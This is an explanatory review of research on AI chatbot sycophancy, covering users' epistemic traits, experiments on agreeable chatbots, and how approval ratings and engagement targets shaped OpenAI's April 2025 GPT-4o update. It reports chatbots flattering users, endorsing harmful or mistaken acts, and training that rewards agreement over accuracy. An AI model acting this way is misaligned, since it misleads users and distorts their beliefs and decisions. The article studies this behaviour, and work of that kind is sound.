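# How users' epistemic traits and chatbots' engagement incentives together shape belief

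## What are epistemic traits, sycophancy and engagement incentives, and how could they interact?

Psychologists study epistemic traits, which are fairly stable differences between people in how they form, test and revise beliefs. For example, some people doubt themselves, check a claim or accept what someone tells them more readily than others do. Many chatbots show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence warrants. The companies that build chatbots may also have an engagement incentive, meaning a reason to favour responses that raise approval ratings, use or return visits. Traits, sycophancy and incentives could all influence a belief in the same direction, or they could counteract one another. Researchers have mostly measured them separately, with few experiments testing them together.

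Suppose Ruth and Daniel both have flu and wrongly believe that antibiotics will clear it up. Both tell the same agreeable chatbot this, but Ruth asks, "Am I right?" and Daniel asks, "What would show that I am wrong?" The chatbot can go along with Ruth by saying yes, but to go along with Daniel it has to give him counter-evidence. The most obvious evidence is that flu is a virus and antibiotics act on bacteria. Ruth ends up more confident in her mistake, while Daniel is corrected. This example is invented, and real cases are less tidy. A sufficiently agreeable chatbot could assure Daniel that very little would show him wrong, and a decent one would correct Ruth without being asked. Daniel's question also doesn't prove that he is the humbler person, because he may have simply read that it is a good question to ask.

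### The traits and their measures

Intellectual humility means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. Krumrei-Mancuso (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Intellectual Humility*, counts over a dozen measures of it. By far the most common kind is the self-report, in which people rate statements about themselves. The study *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* used one of these, the six-item Leary scale, and gives the sample item "I question my own opinions, positions, and viewpoints because they could be wrong." Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's (2016) *Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale* has 22 statements on keeping one's ego out of a disagreement, being open to revising a viewpoint, respecting other people's viewpoints and not being overconfident. One of them is "I am open to revising my important beliefs in the face of new information."

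On some of the 22 statements, respondents lose points if they would rather rely on their own knowledge than ask others for expertise, or if listening to others seldom changes their important opinions. That seems a reasonable way to score humility between people. But if a chatbot repeats a user's mistake, the same openness could make the mistake worse, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a user will resist bad answers.

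A humility score is also an average, because the same person is humbler in some situations than in others. Krumrei-Mancuso reports that this variation can exceed the differences between people. Over weeks, though, the average may be hard to shift. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot for three weeks. Humility scores were practically the same in both groups (d = 0.01, where d is the gap between groups in standard deviations), although some researchers doubt what these questionnaires measure.

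Self-checking is the behaviour of testing one's own belief or a chatbot's answer before accepting it, by seeking counter-evidence or an outside source. The closest established behavioural test is the cognitive reflection test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people a version about a drill and a hammer, and 67 per cent gave the tempting answer while 26 per cent gave the right one.

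Two of the critics who had argued that the reflection test only measures mathematics joined the research team. The researchers compared it with a mathematics test of similar difficulty. The mathematics test was better at predicting numeracy, but the reflection test was better at predicting everything else they tried, including belief in the paranormal and performance on trick questions with little or no mathematics in them. When the researchers told people which answers were wrong and let them try again, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, so some people could solve the problems but had not checked their answers. A chatbot's "good thinking!" would probably remove a reason to check, although this experiment involved no chatbot.

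Catching one's own slip is only part of self-checking, since a person could solve all eight problems and never open a second source. Need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy thinking, is less closely related to self-checking, and it is measured by self-report. *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018) cuts the usual questionnaire from 18 items to six. A typical item from the long form, as worded in *Need for affect, need for cognition, and the desire for independence*, is "I would prefer complex to simple problems." *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* uses a 13-item scale of actively open-minded thinking that is closer to Daniel's question, with statements such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions." It is easy to agree with that statement without acting on it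 in the middle of a flattering conversation, which is the behaviour of interest. A record of what users looked up would measure that behaviour better than any questionnaire.

Credulity is a tendency to accept claims without enough scrutiny of the claim or its source. The standard self-report measure is the Epistemic Trust, Mistrust and Credulity Questionnaire, which Campbell, Tanzer and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a self-report measure of epistemic trust*, tested on samples of 500 and 705 adults in the United Kingdom. One credulity item begins "When I speak to different people, I find myself easily persuaded". The answers fell into three distinct factors, with mistrust and credulity separate rather than at opposite ends of one scale, and Campbell and colleagues note that some people show high levels of both. Such a person might distrust doctors and believe a chatbot,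 but the questionnaire can't be used to test this because its items concern what other people say.

Trust in AI is the expectation that an AI system's answers are reliable. Unlike credulity, it can be sensible, as when someone relies on a chatbot for spelling, which it usually gets right. The simplest measure is another self-report, a single rating. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) asked people who had read a dialogue between a user and an AI assistant, "How much do you trust the source providing this information?" Only 62 per cent of the readers realised that an AI was involved, so the question hardly measured trust in AI for the others. A high rating also can't show credulity unless we know how accurate the source was.

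### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for rather different behaviors. Ibrahim and colleagues list agreeing with false claims, endorsing what a user did in a personal conflict, supporting a user's existing political views, and failing to question how a user frames a problem.

The plainest form of sycophancy is agreement on facts. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calls this informational sycophancy and gives the example of a chatbot that confirms a user's false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. This kind is easy to score because anyone can look up the answer. There is no such answer to look up when a chatbot endorses a user's actions, for example by telling her she was right to walk out of a quarrel. The paper also describes a wider category, cognitive sycophancy, which is uncritical alignment with a user's interpretations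 and judgements. In its example, a student who has failed one exam decides that their whole future is ruined, and the chatbot agrees.

A flattering tone is separate from both. A reply can open with "What a thoughtful question" and then bluntly correct the user, or it can confirm a falsehood with a cold, one-word "correct". Tone overlaps with what Du and colleagues call affective sycophancy, which means feeding the user's emotion, for instance by telling someone furious with a colleague that anybody would feel the same. Praise can also make agreement more persuasive. Du and colleagues imagine a user who wants to put all his retirement savings into one cryptocurrency. They predict, but did not test, that replying "That's a great idea" would do more harm if the chatbot also complimented his expertise in finance. Experimenters can vary agreement while keeping tone constant. Ibrahim and colleagues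 gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and changed only how each responded to the user's views.

A sycophantic answer may also be true. If Ruth had said, correctly, that antibiotics do nothing for flu, the same chatbot might have agreed with that too, but its agreement would not have been evidence that she was right.

### What a developer might aim for

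A developer makes an engagement incentive concrete by choosing what to measure, such as approval, time spent or return visits. Approval is a judgement on a single answer, such as when a user presses a thumbs-up button or a paid rater picks the better of two replies. Time spent means minutes or messages. Return visits measure whether the user comes back the next day or the next month, and for a subscription business they are probably the measure most closely tied to revenue.

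User approval and time spent can favour different replies. A quick yes would probably win Ruth's approval, but it might also end the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in an experiment with 592 people. Participants felt more strongly after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one that they had already talked their situation through enough (d = 0.26). This result concerns a feeling rather than session length, but it suggests that a developer who wanted long sessions might do better with a chatbot that keeps asking questions. Du and colleagues propose questions that make users justify themselves as a way to limit the harms of sycophancy, so a target of time spent need not always favour agreement.

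Whether users return depends partly on what happens after the conversation. Flu usually passes by itself, so Ruth would probably recover, credit the antibiotics and think well of the chatbot that had agreed with her. Her next visit would appear in the developer's figures as a sign of a good answer.

None of this shows that a company has chosen flattery as a policy. Developers also have reasons to avoid it. Many customers pay for correct answers, and obvious flattery brings bad publicity, as it did for OpenAI in April 2025, when the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too sycophantic.

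### Four routes by which traits and incentives can meet

A user's traits can affect how an agreeable answer changes their beliefs (moderation), which chatbot they talk to (selection), how it answers (elicitation) and, through ratings, how its next version behaves (approval training). The evidence for these effects varies in kind and strength. Experiments on users can test moderation and elicitation, while testing selection requires data on what people choose, and testing approval training requires comparisons between models.

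Moderation means that the same chatbot behaviour has a larger or smaller effect depending on a user's trait. For example, Ruth and Daniel both read the sentence "Yes, antibiotics should help," and Daniel believes it less. Rządeczka and colleagues provide a rough illustration. They had 99 Polish students each read one of three dialogues about exercise and mental health, one accurate and two pseudoscientific. Among the 33 who read the accurate dialogue, humility had almost no relation to how credible they found it (a rank correlation of −0.04). Among the 33 who read the most extreme pseudoscience, the humbler students found it less credible (−0.46). This pattern is consistent with moderation, but the groups were small and the difference could be due to chance (p is roughly 0.07 by Fisher's method for comparing correlations). The students also read somebody else's conversation, whereas sycophancy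 would matter when a chatbot agrees with a user's own beliefs.

Selection means that users with different traits choose different chatbots, topics or amounts of use. For example, Daniel tries an agreeable chatbot for a week, finds it useless and moves to a blunter one, while Ruth stays. A year later, a survey might find that the agreeable chatbot's users are more credulous than other people, even if the chatbot had not changed anyone's beliefs. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants talk briefly with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Neither the overall majority nor these reasons show whether credulous people favour the sycophantic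 chatbot more than others do, which is what selection requires.

The first case is elicitation, in which what a user says, and how they say it, changes the chatbot's answer. Du and colleagues suggest that users who write emotionally or rely on intuition draw more agreement, and that users who sound deliberate or sceptical draw less. Their paper is theoretical and has no new data, but it describes two tendencies of language models that could produce this effect. Models mostly wait for a user to take a position before agreeing with it, so an open question gives them less to agree with. They also tend to concede under pressure. If the chatbot first corrects Ruth and she replies that antibiotics worked last time, it may well give way. Elicitation is easy to confuse with moderation because both leave Ruth more wrong than Daniel. Under elicitation, however, they have read different answers, and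 Daniel might have been just as gullible had he read hers.

Approval training changes the model itself. Usually, people rate answers or choose between pairs of them, the developer fits a scoring model that predicts those preferences, and further training shifts the chatbot towards answers with high scores. Du and colleagues trace sycophancy partly to training objectives that favour agreement over accuracy. Users' traits can affect this training through the ratings they give. If many users like Ruth give a thumbs-up when the chatbot agrees with them, the next version may agree more readily with everyone, including careful thinkers like Daniel. Raters may prefer accuracy, and a developer can give accuracy its own weight, so the size of this effect depends on both the raters and the company. Selection could make the effect worse, because if Daniel has already left for the blunter chatbot, the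 developer no longer receives his ratings.

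## Does talking to an agreeable chatbot change what people believe?

On average, people feel surer that they are right after talking to a chatbot told to agree with them than after talking to one told to disagree. But ordinary chatbots don't necessarily entrench beliefs. In the experiment that covered the widest range of decisions, an ordinary chatbot moved people slightly away from the choice they had been leaning towards, even though it flattered them and argued mostly for their side. These findings are compatible because the experiments compared different things.

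### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, agree with users. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered, and had the models answer them too. GPT-4o then sorted the answers by whether they endorsed what the user had done or was planning to do.

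The *Science* paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This figure appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. In the preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), among answers to advice requests that took a clear side, people endorsed the user 39 per cent of the time and the models 87 per cent on average. The models' rate was therefore 48 points higher than the human rate, and more than double it.

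Most answers took no clear side, though, and GPT-4o took one in only 21 per cent of its answers. Of all its answers, 19 per cent explicitly endorsed the user, compared with 12 per cent of the human answers. The 87 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often users who ask for advice will be told they did the right thing, although a vague answer can still sound like approval.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, so the human rate of clearing the poster is zero by design. The models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of the answers that took a side. The rates varied widely by model,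 from 22 per cent for a small Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek. All of these tests took place between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Judging one's own quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives that resembled one of four everyday examples, such as going to an ex's art show without telling one's partner. The researchers chose low-stakes conflicts in which either person could have a reasonable argument.

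Each person discussed the conflict with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to see the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" for the other half. Both sets of instructions called for the same polite, empathic tone.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.03 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points on the same scale (0.22 to 0.75). The repair score averages three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing oneself. The estimates barely change, to 1.08 and 0.53, when Cheng and colleagues adjust for the type of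 conflict and participants' traits. The confidence intervals imply effects of about 0.6 standard deviations on feeling right and 0.3 on repair.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being someone in a dispute whom the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. In one dispute, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants then read one reply that either cleared or blamed them. The reply that cleared them raised their sense of being right by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34 and 1.04 points.

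Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. They apologised or admitted fault in 75 per cent of the letters after a disapproving reply and in 50 per cent after an approving one. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, although no real relative received the letters.

These experiments compare an approving chatbot with a disapproving one. In the live chat, people's ratings were about 5.2 on the scale after talking to the approving chatbot and about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. We don't know how people who had talked to neither would have answered. If they would have given a rating of 4.2, the approving chatbot caused all of the difference; if 4.7, half of it; and if 5.2, none. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. A control group that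 answered the same questions without discussing them with a chatbot would have avoided this problem.

Another reason not to think of the disapproving chatbot as the normal one is that ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at rates much closer to the approving version's when the researchers gave them the participants' conversations. So the experiment compares roughly what users were getting in 2025 with a chatbot much harsher than most of them would ever have used.

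### Political attitudes

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a disagreeing chatbot had the opposite effect. The agreeing chatbot also inflated people's belief that they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

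*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) discusses the study and reports that standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes. These chatbots had no instruction to agree or disagree, and those that did shifted attitudes only sometimes. If standard chatbots don't change attitudes, the difference between an agreeing and a disagreeing chatbot combines two shifts in opposite directions, so it would overstate the effect of agreement alone.

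### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with a no-chat control in March 2026, with 1,510 American adults. They took 30 decision tasks from earlier economics research so that they couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. Some tasks have a correct answer, such as estimating a tax bill. Others depend on what a person wants or thinks fair, such as how much to invest, how many dull counting jobs to do for pay, or how far to redistribute a prize. Most of the choices had real monetary stakes.

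Each participant faced ten tasks. In one of them, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. Whatever she sends doubles, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it gets lost on the way. She first says whether she is leaning towards sending little or a substantial amount. She is then randomly assigned to decide straight away, to chat first with a default chatbot for up to four minutes, or to do the same with a more sycophantic one. The more sycophantic chatbot had one additional instruction: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." Every participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks.

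The default chatbot was sycophantic. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so about 62 of every 100 arguments supported the user's side. On all 30 tasks, it agreed more than it disagreed and flattered more than it criticised.

To see whether this changed decisions, the researchers looked at the gap between the people who had leaned towards a higher answer and those who had leaned towards a lower one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. If a chatbot pushes people further in the direction they were leaning, the gap should widen. The change in the gap is

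effect on those leaning up − effect on those leaning down = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216.

The chatbot shrank the gap between people who leaned up and people who leaned down by about a fifth, with the first group ending lower and the second higher than they would have without it. The estimates showed a narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, a hypothetical question about what to pay for two bags of coffee, showed a widening that came close to statistical significance, and one such result in 30 could easily be chance.

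Few researchers had expected this. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

The chatbot most likely told people things they had overlooked. Its arguments went against the user 38% of the time, and someone who leans towards sending the money has probably already thought of most of the reasons for sending it, so the reasons against are more likely to be new. On the tasks with a correct answer, errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the default chatbot than without one. This also suggests that the chatbot didn't merely confuse people, since random answers would drift towards the middle of a scale too but would be less accurate.

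The conversation also gave people more time to think, which could have changed their beliefs regardless of what the chatbot said. But the effect was no larger on tasks where people deliberated longer, and it depended on what the chatbot said.

For the many tasks without a correct answer, a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement. If someone who wants to keep her $3 is talked into sending half of it, she has moved towards the middle, but whether her decision is better depends on what she values. The default chatbot did make people more certain that they had made the best choice, by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks without a correct answer and 0.14 on tasks with one.

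With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of arguments supported the user, and the gap between the two groups was practically the same as with no chatbot (a change of −0.033, p = 0.34). The additional agreement cancelled the correction but did not push people beyond where they would have ended up alone. The more sycophantic chatbot also tended to improve accuracy less than the default one while increasing certainty more. That result is probably a concern for anyone worried about overconfidence, even though the choices themselves hardly changed.

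### Why the results seem to conflict

The experiments may disagree because they differ in the comparison group, the strength of the instruction to agree, the topic and the outcome measured.

| Study | Agreeing chatbot compared with | Topic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | A disapproving chatbot | A conflict from one's own life | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair |
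| Rathje and colleagues | A disagreeing chatbot and standard models | Four political issues | Extremity and certainty of attitudes |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat, and a default chatbot | 30 economic and social decisions | Choices, mostly for money |

Different comparison groups explain most of why one experiment seems to show harm and another seems to show help. Conlon and Schwardmann's data allow both comparisons. The default chatbot brought the two groups closer together than no chat did, but the more sycophantic chatbot left them 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the default did. Without the no-chat control group, the researchers could have presented the same data as showing that sycophancy polarises decisions. In all three studies, more agreement from the chatbot moved people further towards their own side when everything else was held constant.

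The studies found effects of different sizes. A gap of 0.18 between two groups means that each person moved by about 0.09 standard deviations on average, whereas the difference in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was about 0.6. The scales measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough comparison, but it is too large to ignore.

The instructions account for some of it. Conlon and Schwardmann added one sentence to a friendly chatbot's instructions, while Cheng and colleagues gave their chatbots opposite verdicts to defend for eight rounds, so their two conditions differed much more. The amount of agreement seems to matter. Across tasks and chatbots in the decision experiment, each additional percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with a gap about 0.011 standard deviations wider. If that trend held, a chatbot that gave no counter-arguments would widen the gap by about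 0.2 standard deviations compared with no chat, though this is only an extrapolation. The researchers also sent their opening messages to 54 other models, and none was as one-sided as their more sycophantic chatbot.

The topic probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. A chatbot can calculate a tax bill whatever answer the user hopes for, but in a quarrel it has only the user's account, so it has fewer facts to correct them with. People may also care more about being right in an argument with a sister than in a forecasting exercise. Conlon and Schwardmann expect stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved.

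On the other hand, they found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the effects were larger for imaginary disputes than for real ones, the opposite of what we would expect if having a personal stake made people easier to sway. But participants in the imaginary disputes received a blunt verdict and had no memories of the event to weigh against it, so this comparison is also confounded.

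The role of the outcome measure is the hardest to assess. In the live chat, people's sense of being right shifted about twice as much as their willingness to repair, so beliefs seem to change more than intentions. Actions might change even less. Money may also make people more willing to accept a correction, because they lose money for a wrong answer, while ticking "I should not apologise" costs nothing. But the experiment with mostly paid choices also used impersonal topics and a milder instruction. Nobody has yet had people make a decision with real stakes about a real quarrel after talking to a default chatbot, and compared them with a control group that had no chat.

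### Arguments and flattery

Several of these results suggest that an agreeable chatbot changes beliefs mostly by giving reasons for the user's view, and less through its flattering tone.

Cheng and colleagues compared warm and machine-like versions of the same replies, and also tested telling people that a human had written them. Neither change made a significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the live chat, the approving chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than one message in ten, far less often than the disapproving one. Rathje and colleagues attribute people's more extreme attitudes to the chatbot's one-sided choice of facts, and their enjoyment to its validation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of the change in choices, and flattery was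 the worst.

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence, from spoken conversation. It asked 616 people in Britain to rate, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, before and after the experiment. One group talked by voice for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was given no stance. For two other groups, the model was instructed to maintain a position, but not told to persuade anyone. In one group the position was that feminism had not gone far enough, and in the other that it had gone too far. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views, so that they had also thought about the subject.

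Both chatbots with a set stance moved opinions towards it, and the pro-feminist one moved them further. The chatbot without a stance also moved opinions in the pro-feminist direction. Coding of the transcripts found sycophancy in nearly every conversation, but it was associated only with how people experienced the conversation, not with how much they changed their minds. A chatbot could apparently treat users' views with great respect and still lead them away from those views.

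This fits the other findings, but the missing association is weaker evidence than it may appear. Frantzi and colleagues randomly assigned the stance but not the sycophancy. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave each transcript a yes or no for sycophancy. If nearly every conversation gets a yes, there are few without sycophancy for comparison. The researchers' definition also covers a chatbot that disagrees so gently that the user's view goes unchallenged. Their result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that openly take the user's side and supply arguments for it, the kind the other experiments tested.

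The voice study also shows that a default chatbot can move supporters and opponents in the same direction through a leaning of its own rather than through agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's measure would not detect this shift if both groups moved equally far, because the gap between them would stay the same.

### From averages to individuals

All of these numbers are averages over groups, and different changes in individuals can produce the same average. In the decision experiment, the default chatbot moved people by an average of about 0.1 standard deviations away from their leaning. Everybody may have moved by 0.1, or 60 in every 100 people may have moved away from their leaning by 0.3 while the other 40 moved 0.2 further towards it. The experiment can't show directly which happened, because each person did each task only once, either with a chatbot or without.

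An average effect of zero is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a chatbot makes Ruth more politically extreme and makes Daniel, who asks it for counter-evidence, less extreme by the same amount. A study that averaged their results would show no effect.

Even when the average effect is large, there can be many exceptions. If the ratings in the live chat followed a bell curve, a person picked at random from the approving group would feel more in the right than a person picked at random from the disapproving group only about two times in three. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible, partly because the effect stayed about the same size when they adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The adjustment makes it unlikely that a different mix of people in the two groups produced the result, but it doesn't show that everyone was affected, or affected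 equally.

A small or reassuring average effect also cannot rule out serious harm to a few people. If one participant in 500 had moved two standard deviations towards a bad decision, the average would have changed by 0.004 standard deviations, far less than the margin of error in any of these experiments.

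## Do users reward agreement, and does that reward shape the chatbot?

People generally like a chatbot better when it takes their side than when it challenges them. Companies use people's reactions to train chatbots and to decide which version to release, so this preference could make chatbots more agreeable. OpenAI has said this probably happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. But in the experiments that tested this preference, people who already had a fairly agreeable chatbot did not clearly prefer a more agreeable one.

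### How ratings turn into behaviour

Approval training begins with people's reactions to answers. Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot that antibiotics will clear up her flu. One possible reply agrees with her, and another explains that antibiotics won't help because flu is caused by a virus. The developer shows both replies to 100 raters, and 60 prefer the one that agrees.

Next, the developer fits a scoring model to these preferences. In the usual method, the difference between two replies' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. The odds here are 60 to 40, so the agreeing reply scores higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The developer can then use the model to score any number of replies that no person has rated.

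In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to give replies with higher scores. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. If the strength of that penalty is β, training that fully succeeds gives

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × exp(0.41 ÷ β).

Suppose the chatbot agreed with Ruth half the time before training. With β = 1, it agrees 60 per cent of the time after training, which matches the share of raters who preferred agreement. With β = 0.1, it agrees about 98 per cent of the time. A small majority of raters can therefore produce a chatbot that almost always agrees. If 60 raters had preferred the correction, the same training would have produced a chatbot that almost always corrects Ruth.

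Agreement can get higher ratings even from raters who don't like falsehoods, because some of them may share Ruth's mistake and think the wrong reply is right. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training with human feedback, adds that a model can seem more helpful by assuming the user is right.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) described the problem early. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites it as evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour replies that agree with the user, even when those replies are no more truthful. Raters may still prefer a correction on many questions.

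Approval is rarely the only thing a developer rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several other considerations, including whether answers are correct, safe and in line with the company's written rules for its models. The outcome depends on how much weight each one gets. As a simplified example, take a reward with two parts:

reward = a × accuracy + (1 − a) × share of users who approve.

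Suppose the correction scores 1 for accuracy and half of users approve of it, while the agreeing reply scores 0 and 80 per cent approve. Agreement earns the higher reward only if a, the weight on accuracy, is below about 0.23. If the developer's accuracy check is poor and gives the agreeing reply 0.7, agreement wins whenever a is below 0.5. If Ruth asks whether she was right to walk out of a quarrel, there may be no correct answer to check against. Both replies then get the same accuracy score, and even a tiny weight on approval gives the higher reward to whichever reply more users approve of.

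### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said that the updated model had flattered users and had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI assessed it separately. The company's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. In the simplified example above, this is like lowering *a*.

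OpenAI had the training data and little reason to invent an embarrassing explanation, so its account deserves some weight. But it is a cautious diagnosis of a single case. Neither post compares the same model trained with and without the clicks, which would isolate their effect. OpenAI also suspected that the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

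The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and none of the tests it required for release tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call".

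Approval had therefore served both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the result. An A/B test that relies on thumbs-up clicks is a poor way to catch a fault that increases them.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first and shorter of its two posts, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice has consequences the user notices. But somebody who takes a chatbot's advice not to apologise may never find out what an apology would have done, and could stay satisfied for years. In the second post, OpenAI promised the more direct remedy of adding tests for sycophancy and letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

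### Return visits as a measure of success

In its second post, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests but doesn't specify which patterns. The New York Times later published a more detailed account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

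Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial inside OpenAI. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company monitors return visits because it takes them as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

Other parts of the account rest on unnamed sources. Four employees told the reporters that users in the A/B test preferred the version that became the April update and were more likely to return to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that this version had seemed off to the team, and the reporters describe it as too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going. They also write that OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight in training to exchanges that users had liked. This explanation is simpler than the one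 OpenAI gave in its post, where it attributed the problem to a combination of changes.

If the four employees are right, return visits helped OpenAI choose between finished versions of the model. Neither OpenAI's posts nor the newspaper reports that OpenAI also used return visits as a reward in training. Choosing between versions can still favour agreement, but the choice is limited to the few versions that engineers have built, and the people choosing can overrule the figures. The A/B result is also weak evidence that agreement itself brings users back, because the update changed more than the model's agreeableness.

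Withdrawing the April update didn't remove all of the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A company may therefore keep a sycophantic model for reasons unrelated to engagement.

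In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". His message linked to a memo that included a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent by year's end. A target like this makes it harder to keep a less agreeable model if people use it less, though OpenAI could also pursue the goal with better answers, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone ordered more flattery. This evidence covers one company in 2025, and its measures may have changed since.

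### What people prefer in experiments

An experiment can change only a chatbot's agreeableness, which OpenAI's A/B test didn't do. But researchers have compared agreeable chatbots with quite different alternatives.

Cheng and colleagues had people discuss a conflict in an eight-round live chat with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. People rated the approving chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher in quality on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use it again for similar questions (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.88). The researchers describe this second difference as a 13 per cent increase, which implies a rise from about 4.7 to 5.3. At about 4.7, even people whose chatbot had disapproved were, on average, slightly inclined to use it again.

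Ibrahim and colleagues used a milder comparison, a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives. In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one felt they received more emotional support (d = 0.54) and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much practical advice or new perspective they felt they received (d = 0.07).

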